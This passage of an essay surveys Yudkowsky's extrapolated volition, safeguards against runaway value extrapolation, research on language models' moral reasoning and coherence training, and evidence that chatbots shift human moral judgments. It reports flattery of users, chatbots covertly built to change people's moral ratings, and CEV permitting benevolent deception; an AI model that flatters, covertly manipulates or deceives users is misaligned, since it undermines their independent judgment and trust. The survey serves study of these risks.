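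Yudkowsky gives a stranger example, in which al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence fear making a moral mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist doing the same work. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they advise him to extrapolate everybody's wishes. To be consistent, they must follow that advice themselves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a story of fundamentalists and an atheist who discover that they share a single CEV, and concludes that this framing of alignment is not very useful. In Yudkowsky's version, however, the two sides agree only on a procedure, which the al-Qaeda programmers accept partly because they expect it to show everyone the truth of Islam.

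*Societal and technological progress* (2025) criticises the assumption that there is a coherent set of human values to discover. It proposes asking "How can we live together?" instead. Yudkowsky did not strictly assume this coherence, since he allowed that humanity might want nothing coherent. But he gave an idealised version of humanity authority over people's present wishes, which the paper also rejects. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. It aims to help many different people and organisations pursue their own goals as AI develops.

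These approaches put less pressure on anyone's commitments. Marta and her utilitarian friend can live in the same city without agreeing about the lessons. But eighteenth-century merchants lived together peacefully while investing in slave ships, so a society concerned only with how its members get along still needs a way to notice whom it has left out.

### Which idealised self should people trust?

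Philosophers met similar problems when they tried to define what is good for a single person. According to what Connie Rosati named *ideal-adviser theories*, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. The theories use this ideal self's advice because its own wishes may be useless to you. For example, it has no wish to look up film times because it already knows them, but you may need to look them up.

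Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) examine whether four objections that David Sobel raised against these theories also apply to CEV:

- People's outlooks change over time, so each person has many ideal selves, who may give conflicting advice.
- Perhaps people can judge some lives only by living them, and living one makes them biased about another. An ideal self would then have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But the self that remembers everything may be unable to judge the lives as it did while living them.
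- The process of forgetting and remembering might drive the ideal self insane.
- After experiencing near-perfection, the ideal self might decide that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead, much as someone might think about life after a severe brain injury.

The second objection matters most for attachments. Someone who has never loved a particular child may not understand what Marta would lose by treating her daughter like everyone else, and someone who has may be unable to assess a life of impartial service fairly. More information about violin lessons would not give the AI a neutral judge.

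Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that CEV has an easier task than an ideal-adviser theory, because it only has to help an AI find out reasonably well what is good for someone, not define it. They suggest using Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which versions of one person from different times and lines of development vote and make trades. This combines the conflicting voices and requires no amnesia. The members may still decide that the real person would be better off dead, and none of them will have lived every life they are comparing.

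In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted a procedure a machine could at least approximate. A chess program can't follow an instruction to make "good moves" until someone defines winning. Similarly, an AI could combine a model of someone's decisions with its own better knowledge to work out that a thirsty person reaching for a glass of bleach really wants water. He conceded that getting consistent advice from an accurate model of a messy human mind would be much harder than working out the thirsty person's wish.

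Someone still has to choose the procedure for extrapolating human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why people who do not believe in an objective moral truth should fit principles to their intuitions at all, when they could do what seems reasonable in each case. He also imagines a "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light, but he cannot explain their value to the present Joe. The present Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become an alien whose values happen to have developed from Joe's.

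Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure to settle the matter. One is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks, such as giving them full information. But if facts don't determine what we should value, more facts won't determine how much weight Marta should give to simplicity and how much to her existing commitments. Another is to use the procedure that the person endorses now. People may be torn about that too, and it is unclear why their views about how to reflect should override everything else they care about. The last is to use the procedure that their ideal self would endorse, which is circular because the choice of procedure determines who the ideal self is. A person brainwashed into loving paperclips could sincerely approve of the brainwashing.

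Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their possible future selves as advisers, but must decide for themselves how far to trust them. A friend of his worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, and even the parts of himself that would lead to it.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents a later version of Yudkowsky's idea that applies to one person at a time. This version uses standards the person would endorse to separate valid arguments from those that "merely change our minds". It also extrapolates what is right from the person's actual mind, so a pill that made them want to murder children would not make murder right. This answers Armstrong's comparison to torture, but it may not stop his chain, because Armstrong 1 could sincerely think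 that removing arbitrary distinctions is a valid way to argue.

### Can a safeguard stop Armstrong without protecting a racist?

A good safeguard should prevent Armstrong 1 from becoming Armstrong 7 while still allowing people to correct serious moral errors. A useful second case is a committed racist who will refuse any change he expects to end his racism. Readers of Armstrong's post suggested several safeguards, which are compared here with the parliament by how each would probably handle the two cases.

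| Safeguard | Armstrong's chain | The racist |
|---|---|---|
| Each self must approve the next | It continues, because each self chose the next. | He refuses the first change that he thinks leads away from racism. |
| The original self can veto the final values | It stops. | He vetoes any correction. |
| At most two or three steps | It stops at Armstrong 3 or 4. | He may improve, if the steps do not need his consent. |
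| A parliament of extrapolated selves | The result depends on how many members think like Armstrong 7. | The result depends on how many members have given up racism. |

The veto stops the chain most reliably, but it also protects the racist's views completely, as the reader who proposed it admitted. Another reader suggested a less rigid version, in which the AI simulates an argument between the first self and the last and accepts the last self's values only if the first is convinced. The racist could then learn something, but Armstrong 7 might be clever enough to manipulate Armstrong 1 into agreeing. To rule that out, the AI might have to give Armstrong 1 all the morally relevant facts. One critic replied that an AI able to identify those facts would not need CEV.

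Limiting the number of extrapolation steps avoids the destruction of all life. It does not preserve personal attachments, because Armstrong needs only two steps to become a perfect utilitarian towards humans. The limit's effect also depends on what the AI counts as a step, since two large steps could change someone's values more than seven small ones. The proposal also lets the extrapolated self raise the limit later, so the changes could resume.

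A parliament handles both cases better if its members come from many different paths. A few copies of Armstrong 7 could not outvote the rest, and some versions of the racist would have grown up among the people he despises. But if extrapolation has a strong attractor, most members will already have reached it, leaving the parliament least diverse in the case where diversity is most needed. Requiring agreement among all of humanity has the same weakness, because it would filter out one man's strange conclusions but not a conclusion that almost everyone reaches by the same route.

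Other people would take some decisions away from the extrapolated selves. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV would let an AI deceive people if idealised humanity endorsed benevolent deception. It proposes fixed minimum requirements for accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which no extrapolated wish can override. Requiring accuracy would challenge a racist who relies on false beliefs about other people. But Armstrong 7 could be accurate, honest and competent while destroying all life, so only the rules could stop him, and someone has to write them. Yudkowsky refused to build a list of rights into CEV because he expected at least three of any ten he wrote to be wrong.

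Yudkowsky's safeguard was to make it easier for distant selves to forbid things than to demand them. If people's distant selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but perhaps it should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This handles both cases fairly well. Armstrong 7's plan to end all life is a demand from an incomprehensible self, so the AI would need overwhelming agreement before acting on it. The racist's later selves could stop him from using the AI to oppress people, even if they could not make him become like them. But a self who valued everything could also forbid a great deal, including farming and quarrying. Yudkowsky also later decided that a set of rules including this one might not be part of the initial design.

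He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. He was unsure whether this was wise, because he expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. An American judge in 1800 might have been delighted to learn that slavery would end, but still have rejected that future on learning that black and white people would marry each other.

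## What kind of moral reasoning do AI systems produce?

People already take moral questions to AI systems, though no one has built a machine that extrapolates people's values. Most of these systems are *language models*, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Marta could describe the housing list and the violin lessons to one of them and ask what she should do. Whether the answer pushes her towards a moral system depends on the reasons it contains, and on whether those reasons would stay the same if she phrased the question differently.

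The reasons AI systems give will probably be general ones. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including a broken promise and stolen food. They used other models to sort the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles in the top two stages. Those two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers but only about 20% of human adults' reasoning. The third stage, where people reason from what a good friend or relative would do, accounted for 3% of the models' answers and about 15% of adults' reasoning.

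The models reasoned in this style whatever the dilemma, and telling them to think step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training on human approval teaches models what mature moral reasoning sounds like. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage.

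A high score on Kohlberg's scale suggests that a model would give Marta the kind of reason her colleague asked for, and would seldom say "because she's your daughter". But it doesn't mean that the model has a moral system. A model that appealed to human dignity in one answer and to total welfare in the next could score as highly as a strict Kantian.

### Do the answers agree with one another?

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models contradict themselves when the situation and the ethical outlook stay the same. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The others concern library funding, a hospital budget and an employee who has repeatedly broken company rules. For each scenario they wrote nine questions,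 three each in the language of duty, consequences and virtue. They put the 36 questions to three small open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B (from 2024) and Mistral-7B (from 2023). Human annotators and AI agents then translated the answers into logical formulas, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers about the same scenario in the same ethical language.

The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, comes from the dementia scenario in the language of duty, where seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted, and two-thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and outlook produced no conflict.

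Some of the conflicts are also slight. One question about the dementia case included the claim that lying to the mother violates a universal duty, and another included the claim that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above protecting her. Llama's answer to the first was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and its answer to the second was that the choice depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a failure to align, because the first answer describes what the judgment rests on while the second states an obligation. Most people would consider them the same cautious answer.

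The library case should worry someone seeking advice more, because Llama's advice moved part of the way towards whichever side the wording favoured. When the question was worded to stress how much rural branches would gain from extra money, Llama's answer was that funding them was morally correct. When it was worded to stress that equal funding would overwhelm the busy branches, the answer was that a utilitarian could justify favouring the busy ones, though it still leaned towards equal access.

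Larger and newer models seem more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Ten of the cases came in two wordings, and every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in at least nine of the ten. Madur compared only verdicts, while Nokhiz and colleagues compared reasons, so both results could hold for the same model. Reasons do seem less stable in Madur's other results. When Madur switched on the models' extended reasoning, their verdicts changed in 1% to 9% of scenarios, but the ethical theory they named as their basis changed in 9% to 19%.

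Extended reasoning also made some models judge similar cases more consistently. Madur presented ten cases in three versions each, which differed only in a detail such as a person's race, nationality or criminal history. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave differing verdicts in three of the ten cases without extended reasoning and in one with it. Three of the five models improved and none got worse, but the improvements were only one or two cases each, and a detail like criminal history may sometimes justify a different verdict. Still, people whose verdict depended on whether a man was called Tyrone or Chip would have benefited from the same correction.

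### Does more reasoning make the answers more utilitarian?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, found that as ChatGPT's abilities grew, it gave more utilitarian answers to the trolley problem and the footbridge case. They compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-mini. o1-mini is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. The tendency may be older than reasoning models, since Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim found that GPT-4, released in 2023, gave utilitarian answers even when they told it to base its decisions on duty.

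Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the comparison with four models and several wordings. Pfeffer and colleagues had asked "Should I pull the lever?" without describing the case. Himmelreich also tried describing the case in full, and asking whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of answers that favoured sacrificing one person to save five.

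| Model | Trolley, original wording | Trolley, "permissible?" | Footbridge, described in full | Footbridge, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (2025, reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (2025, reasoning) | 86 | 97 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's low score on the original trolley question came mostly from refusals and evasive answers, which disappeared when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was permissible. So in that case, reasoning made the models more decisive but no more utilitarian. In the footbridge case, the reasoning models approved of the sacrifice more often, at least when Himmelreich described the case in full. But GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason before answering, approved most often. GPT-4o's answers also changed with the date of testing, as its approval on the original trolley question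 fell from 30% to 14% in nine days.

Himmelreich suggests that these models have a utilitarian "default", which reaches huge numbers of people whether or not the model reasons. The evidence for this default comes mainly from the trolley case, where most people would also divert the trolley. The footbridge case is a better test, and the models' answers to it depend almost entirely on how the question is worded.

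Other experiments suggest that models reason more from duty. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The models cited duties and fairness more than consequences when they reasoned before choosing, but consequences came up more when they chose first and explained afterwards. So asking for a verdict and then a justification may produce a more utilitarian account than asking the model to think first. More capable models also relied more on consequences when the groups differed in size, and more on duties when the groups were the same size.

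These findings are compatible if the alternative to utilitarianism is following rules rather than ordinary intuition. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reports that models that answer quickly stay closer to human intuitions, while models that reason tend towards "consequentialist or rule-based choices", sometimes at the expense of privacy and autonomy. A strict rule can override Marta's attachment to her daughter as easily as a welfare calculation can. If this pattern holds more widely, reasoning moves models towards general principles, and the case and the wording influence which principle they use.

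Madur's results give that idea limited support. With or without extended reasoning, the models labelled at least 75% of their own answers as utilitarian or duty-based, and rarely as care ethics or virtue ethics. But extended reasoning shifted the shares by no more than about five percentage points, and not in a consistent direction. Madur had also told every model to choose a theory from a list and state its principle in one sentence, which is roughly what Marta's colleague did to her. None of the 16 kinds of reason that Samway and colleagues looked for appeals to the chooser's own friends or family, because everyone in the car-crash scenarios is a stranger. Experiments like these could easily miss how models handle attachment.

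Discussion among models has a clearer effect. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas for six rounds in pairs or threes, then rate how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. They tested six models, two of them from 2024. In dilemmas where someone has to do the harm directly, such as the footbridge dilemma, all six rated the harm more acceptable after discussion than when answering alone, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Where the harm was indirect, discussion made no significant difference.

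Groups of people shift in the same direction, but Keshmirian and colleagues think the models do so for different reasons, such as greater impartiality. Their evidence for this is weak. They report that impartial concern rose in groups, but most of their estimates for individual models have the opposite sign. The shift matters most for systems in which several models confer before anyone sees an answer.

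### Training a model to agree with itself

So far, any push towards system is a by-product of how developers train models to be useful. Developers can also train for agreement directly. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain how a model can become more accurate without anyone telling it which of its new answers are right. It starts with a set of questions and one answer to each, and then repeats three steps:

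1. Pick a question and set its current answer aside.
2. Have the model answer it again, with the other questions and answers in view as examples.
3. Put the new answer in place of the old one.

Answers that fit the others tend to survive, and answers that don't tend to disappear. The process favours sets of answers with high *coherence*, which Qiu and colleagues define as the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole set:

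coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

Each term measures how predictable one answer is from those before it, so a set of answers scores well if it looks like what one would expect from the model's training text. The formula does not refer to contradictions or principles, so coherence in this sense is neither consistency nor systematicity.

This can favour a minority's views. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the effect with sauces for burgers and fries, but the same numbers work for ethics. Suppose one question asks whether Marta should give the lesson money to charity, and another asks whether a parent should save two strangers before their own child. In the text the model learned from, 30% of people give the impartial answer to both. The other 70% answer each question with either "parents may choose" or "parents must put their child first", and they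 split evenly among the four possible combinations, with 17.5% giving each. The impartial answer is then the least common on either question alone, with 30% against 35% for each of the others, but the pair of impartial answers is the most common pair, with 30% against 17.5% for each of the others.

The method favors whole outlooks that many people share, such as a well-known moral theory. It could also preserve both of Marta's commitments, even though no principle unites them. If most people who write about fairness at work also write about devotion to their children, each commitment would predict the other, and the model would keep both.

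Qiu and colleagues say that reflective equilibrium describes where such a process can end, and they cite the formal model by Beisbart and colleagues as a forerunner. They treat a debate between two copies of a model as the smallest case. One copy argues for a claim and the other against it, and each rewrites its argument in reply to the other until the two arguments fit together. Like the formal model, coherence training adjusts every part in light of the rest, but it has no separate score for faithfulness. In early runs the process was unstable and sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of poor answers. To make it work, the researchers had to add some conservatism by having the model draw half of its new answers using only the context it began with.

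They then tested it on school maths problems with a small model from 2024. Over 40 rounds, accuracy on 100 problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and accuracy on problems outside the training set rose from about 30% to 40%.

Qiu and colleagues did not test any moral questions, and their theory gives little reason to expect the same gains there. The method works if the true set of answers is more coherent than a typical set, as judged by the original model. They accept that when this condition fails, the process may settle on answers that are coherent but false. For example, a model trained on British writing from 1750 might have rated support for the slave trade as highly coherent with the rest of its training data. They reply that mistaken ideologies almost always turn out to clash with new observations, and give the idea of universal human rights as an example. But a slave merchant could reject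 that idea without denying any observable fact, such as the number of people who had died.

Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that the method can make a model's answers more alike. They ran 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as how to cope with losing a job. The scientific answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers admit that they chose the set-up that showed this most clearly, and the experiment measured only style. If moral answers behaved similarly, a model that at first thought about public office and family in different ways could end up thinking about both in the same way.

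### What mathematics has that ethics lacks

In the maths experiment, individual runs peaked at an average of 45.9% before falling back, so Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early. They could see the decline because every problem had a known answer. Samway and colleagues point out that moral reasoning has no objective standard to check it against.

Moral reasoning differs even more from mathematical proof. A proof-checking program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and it rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive. It could also check Huemer's derivation of the repugnant conclusion and would presumably accept it, but that would not show whether the benign addition principle is true. The program doesn't test mathematical axioms either, but mathematicians seldom abandon an axiom because they dislike a theorem, whereas in ethics an unwelcome conclusion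 is often the best reason people have to doubt a premise.

Some parts of a moral argument can be checked against outside evidence. Whether the lesson money would do more good abroad is largely a question of fact, and a model that knows more about aid could correct Marta on it. But she can test an answer about how much that should matter to her as a mother only against her other judgments, and training for coherence has already adjusted the model's answers to pass that test.

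### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

If nobody can check a model's moral answers directly, its developers might at least be able to defend the process that produced them. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) proposes that developers treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, as a search for wide reflective equilibrium. Brophy compares the raw text a model learns from to a person's unexamined intuitions, human ratings of its answers to considered judgments, and written guidelines to moral principles. Ethics, law and science supply the background theories.

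Writing in May 2025, Brophy thought that practice at the time fell short because developers used principles to correct a model's answers but did not use the answers to correct the principles. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a written set of principles, and Brophy's examples include "Promote human flourishing". The model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then learns from the answers that an AI judge prefers on the same basis. Under this method, an intuition that is hard to justify systematically would have no recognised way to count against a principle, though it could still influence the model through the ratings of people who share it. Developers could use answers to correct principles by rewriting a principle whenever a model that follows it gives advice that people are confident is wrong.

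Two-way revision would give Marta's kind of commitment a better chance, but only if the people doing the revising share it or listen to someone who does. Brophy accepts that models have no convictions of their own, so their designers do the reflecting. Brophy recommends feedback from many communities and more than one constitution, and also suggests having models with different moral outlooks argue with one another. Developers who try this would need to check whether the discussion itself changes the verdict. It did for Keshmirian and colleagues, although their groups were made up of copies of a single model.

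Brophy writes that a model's lack of emotion may guard against some forms of partiality. That is an advantage in software that ranks applicants for flats. But when Marta asks about her daughter, she wants help thinking about partiality, and the model has no attachment of its own to compare with hers.

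## Could AI systems speed up drift in human values?

Marta can ask an AI system for moral advice at any hour, and it will never run out of arguments. If millions of people do the same, a society's values could change faster than anyone can tell whether the change is an improvement. This worry rests on five claims:

- People ask AI systems about moral questions.
- The answers change their judgments.
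- The changes last.
- The changes run in a common direction.
- Later models learn from the changed views and reinforce them.

A society's values will shift only if many people's values move in the same direction. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for drift in individuals, which could happen without any common direction or any effect on later models.

### Who asks for moral advice?

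Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026, which left about 639,000 after counting each user only once. In about 38,000 of these (6%), someone asked what they should do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those conversations, and ethics was one of five smaller categories that made up the rest. But the researchers filed each conversation under its main topic, so they probably put many moral questions in other categories. They might have filed Marta's question about the violin lessons under parenting or personal finance.

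Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for a more extreme behavior, users handing their moral judgment over to the AI. In severe cases, a user does this systematically, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance". Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily.

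Dillion and colleagues, cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), found that people can rate a model's moral advice as highly as a professional ethicist's, or higher. This confidence may be misplaced. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that their verdicts often flipped when the researchers told the same story from another point of view or asked for the verdict in a different format.

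There is good evidence that people ask AI systems for advice, but much less about how that advice affects them because, as Anthropic acknowledges, researchers cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

### Do the answers change people's judgments?

Nokhiz and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about trolley problems. The advice still shifted people's judgments, and people underestimated how much it had influenced them.

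Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had people judge the trolley and footbridge dilemmas and then showed them an argument by ChatGPT for the opposite view. Slightly more people reversed their footbridge judgment than their trolley judgment, although the researchers had expected the footbridge judgment to be harder to shift because it rests on a stronger emotional reaction.

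For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from the 2024 model GPT-4o. One argued from duties and rules and the other from utilitarian principles. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then judged each case themselves. In ten dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a better outcome overall. In the other ten it would not, so both outlooks opposed it. The researchers compared answers across the two sets to measure separately how far people accepted harm only when it did enough good (a utilitarian inclination) and how far they rejected it even then (a deontological inclination).

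In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly, which is close to what Marta would do if she moved her cousin up the list. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The researchers concealed the first chatbot's purpose. It argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

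| Experiment | Participants | Change straight afterwards | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamura and colleagues | 130 | 32% reversed their trolley judgment and 37% their footbridge judgment | not measured |
| Lyu and colleagues, first experiment | 124 | The two groups differed by 0.90 (deontological inclination) and 0.98 (utilitarian) | 0.53 and 0.73 |
| Lyu and colleagues, second experiment | 274 | Each chatbot strengthened its own inclination, by 0.77 (deontological) and 0.67 (utilitarian) compared with no chatbot | not measured |
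| Teng and colleagues | 53 (47 at follow-up) | Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after arguments for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after arguments for leniency | 4.7 and 6.8 |

The figures for Lyu and colleagues' study are in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.9 means the average person in one group scored higher than about 82% of the other group.

These are large effects for short conversations, but each design has a weakness. Everyone in the experiment by Tamura and colleagues read a counterargument from ChatGPT, so it is unclear how many would have reversed their judgment after reading a person's argument or reconsidering on their own. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. If that is right, AI's main advantage is that it can produce more arguments and reach more people.

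The chatbot in the experiment by Teng and colleagues always argued towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, which could explain the shift, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out. Participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants didn't notice the influence. Asking them directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

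Participants in these experiments had nothing at stake, and those who were unsure of their first judgment were more likely to reverse it. Marta's devotion to her daughter should therefore be much harder to shift than an opinion about trolleys. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Landes and colleagues found that people seldom adopt badly justified moral advice from an AI, but Luettgau and colleagues found that people report following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

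The effect on wider attitudes was uneven. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, people's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less than their ratings of the acts. Lyu and colleagues' second experiment also asked about 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia, mandatory vaccination and limits on gun ownership. They estimate that by making people more deontological, the rule-based chatbot lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11, although it had never discussed politics. The utilitarian chatbot's influence on people's inclinations had no detectable effect on their views of any policy. The researchers suggest that people who care about consequences can still disagree about what those will be, whereas people who fear breaking a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are. If so, some AI advisers might slow moral change.

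One popular safeguard is to have AI systems leave the conclusion to the user. In both experiments by Lyu and colleagues, participants made every final judgment themselves, and their judgments still moved towards the chatbot's principles. An AI that leaves the decision to Marta can therefore still influence how she decides.

### Do the changes last?

The longest follow-ups in these experiments came about two weeks after the conversations. In both cases, participants judged the same dilemmas or acts they had discussed, so some may have remembered their answers. Lyu and colleagues think their participants had internalised the arguments, but new dilemmas would have tested this better.

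In these experiments, the deontological shift reportedly faded somewhat over the two weeks while the utilitarian shift remained stable. But the utilitarian scores seem to have slipped a little too, and a significant decline in only one group does not show that the two declines differed. The results therefore don't establish that utilitarian arguments have a more lasting effect than others, which would matter a great deal if true. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that changes last for two weeks, but no evidence about whether they last for years.

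### Do the changes run in a common direction?

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which way the chatbots pushed people. The results therefore show that chatbots can push people in several directions, but not which way ordinary AI systems push them.

There are some signs that AI models share moral tendencies. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on models, finds that they generally have a rationalist, consequentialist and harm-avoiding moral profile. This fits the finding by Kasat and colleagues that models rarely reason from close relationships. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that models differ from one another as well as from a representative sample of people. Kirgis used Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations, which sorts moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness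 and loyalty. The differences grew as models became more capable, so the values of people who rely on different models might drift apart.

Flattery would also make people's values less likely to drift in a common direction, because it would reinforce what each person already thinks. If Marta complained about her colleague to a flattering adviser, it would take her side, and she would become more attached to her existing view. Anthropic found that Claude excessively agreed with or praised the user in 9% of conversations about personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Its researchers then trained a newer model on invented conversations in which users push back, and that model flattered users half as often as its predecessor in conversations about relationships.

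The best evidence that AI makes people more alike comes from creative work. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises experiments in which ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. Brainstorming with a model also produced a narrower range of ideas. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study of story revision in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept more of it. It also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks, which could mean that people understand each other better or that they have become more alike. None of this is direct evidence about moral commitments.

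A possible remedy is for AI advisers to present rival moral outlooks instead of one. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gives this some support. In its simulations, a neutral model that did not adapt to the individual changed a varied group's discussion least, though language models also played the people. But Marta may still take a list of rival theories to mean that she has to choose one. To be fair to her, the adviser should include the option of keeping both of her commitments without a theory that unites them, and defend it as carefully as it defends utilitarianism.

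### Do changed views feed back into later models?

*Doom Researching* (2026) describes a mechanism that Peterson named *knowledge collapse*. Models tend to produce typical ideas from their training data. People who use the models see mostly these ideas, which then shape what they write. Developers train new models on that writing, and the range of ideas narrows again.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how such a loop could entrench false beliefs. In its model, many users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Users combine their own observations with the AI's estimate, which the AI bases on the users' estimates. The users mistake the AI's estimate for independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice.

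The result depends on three numbers: how many users there are (n), how much weight the AI gives each user's belief (λ₁), and how much weight each user gives the AI's (λ₂). A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. Each time confidence travels from the users to the AI and back, the loop multiplies it by

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is above 1, the recycled confidence outgrows the real evidence, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. Otherwise the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and after ten round trips 12% of the recycled confidence remains. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after ten trips the confidence has grown almost sevenfold.

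Even a billion users would not automatically push the product above 1, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people give each member of a large group less weight. The model is also hard to apply to ethics, because it assumes that users keep making fresh observations of the truth. Marta's feelings about her daughter might count as moral observations if moral realism is true. But if her talks with the AI have already changed those feelings, they are no longer independent of it.

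The researchers also simulated the loop by having GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people who consulted an authority about four topics, including population decline. They didn't know that the authority got its views from the group. Opinions on every topic gathered near one extreme. The simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what can happen when trust is strong, but it doesn't measure how much trust real people have.

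The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations that real users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over one year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree and counted a set of messages as more diverse when its concepts were further apart. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend also turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced the old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

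This is the weakest of the five claims. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and are not sure what caused the drops. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they value. Someone who uses it more for tax returns and less for arguments about religion may have the same religious convictions as before. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), nobody has yet studied the complete loop, in which people's more uniform behaviour becomes training data for the systems that made it uniform. Whether the loop closes will depend on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on the advice.

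### What would acceleration mean?

A toy calculation with invented figures shows why the pace of argument could matter. Suppose each strong argument removes 1% of a person's remaining original commitments. After n arguments, the share remaining is 0.99ⁿ, so ten arguments leave about 90% and 520 leave about 0.5%.

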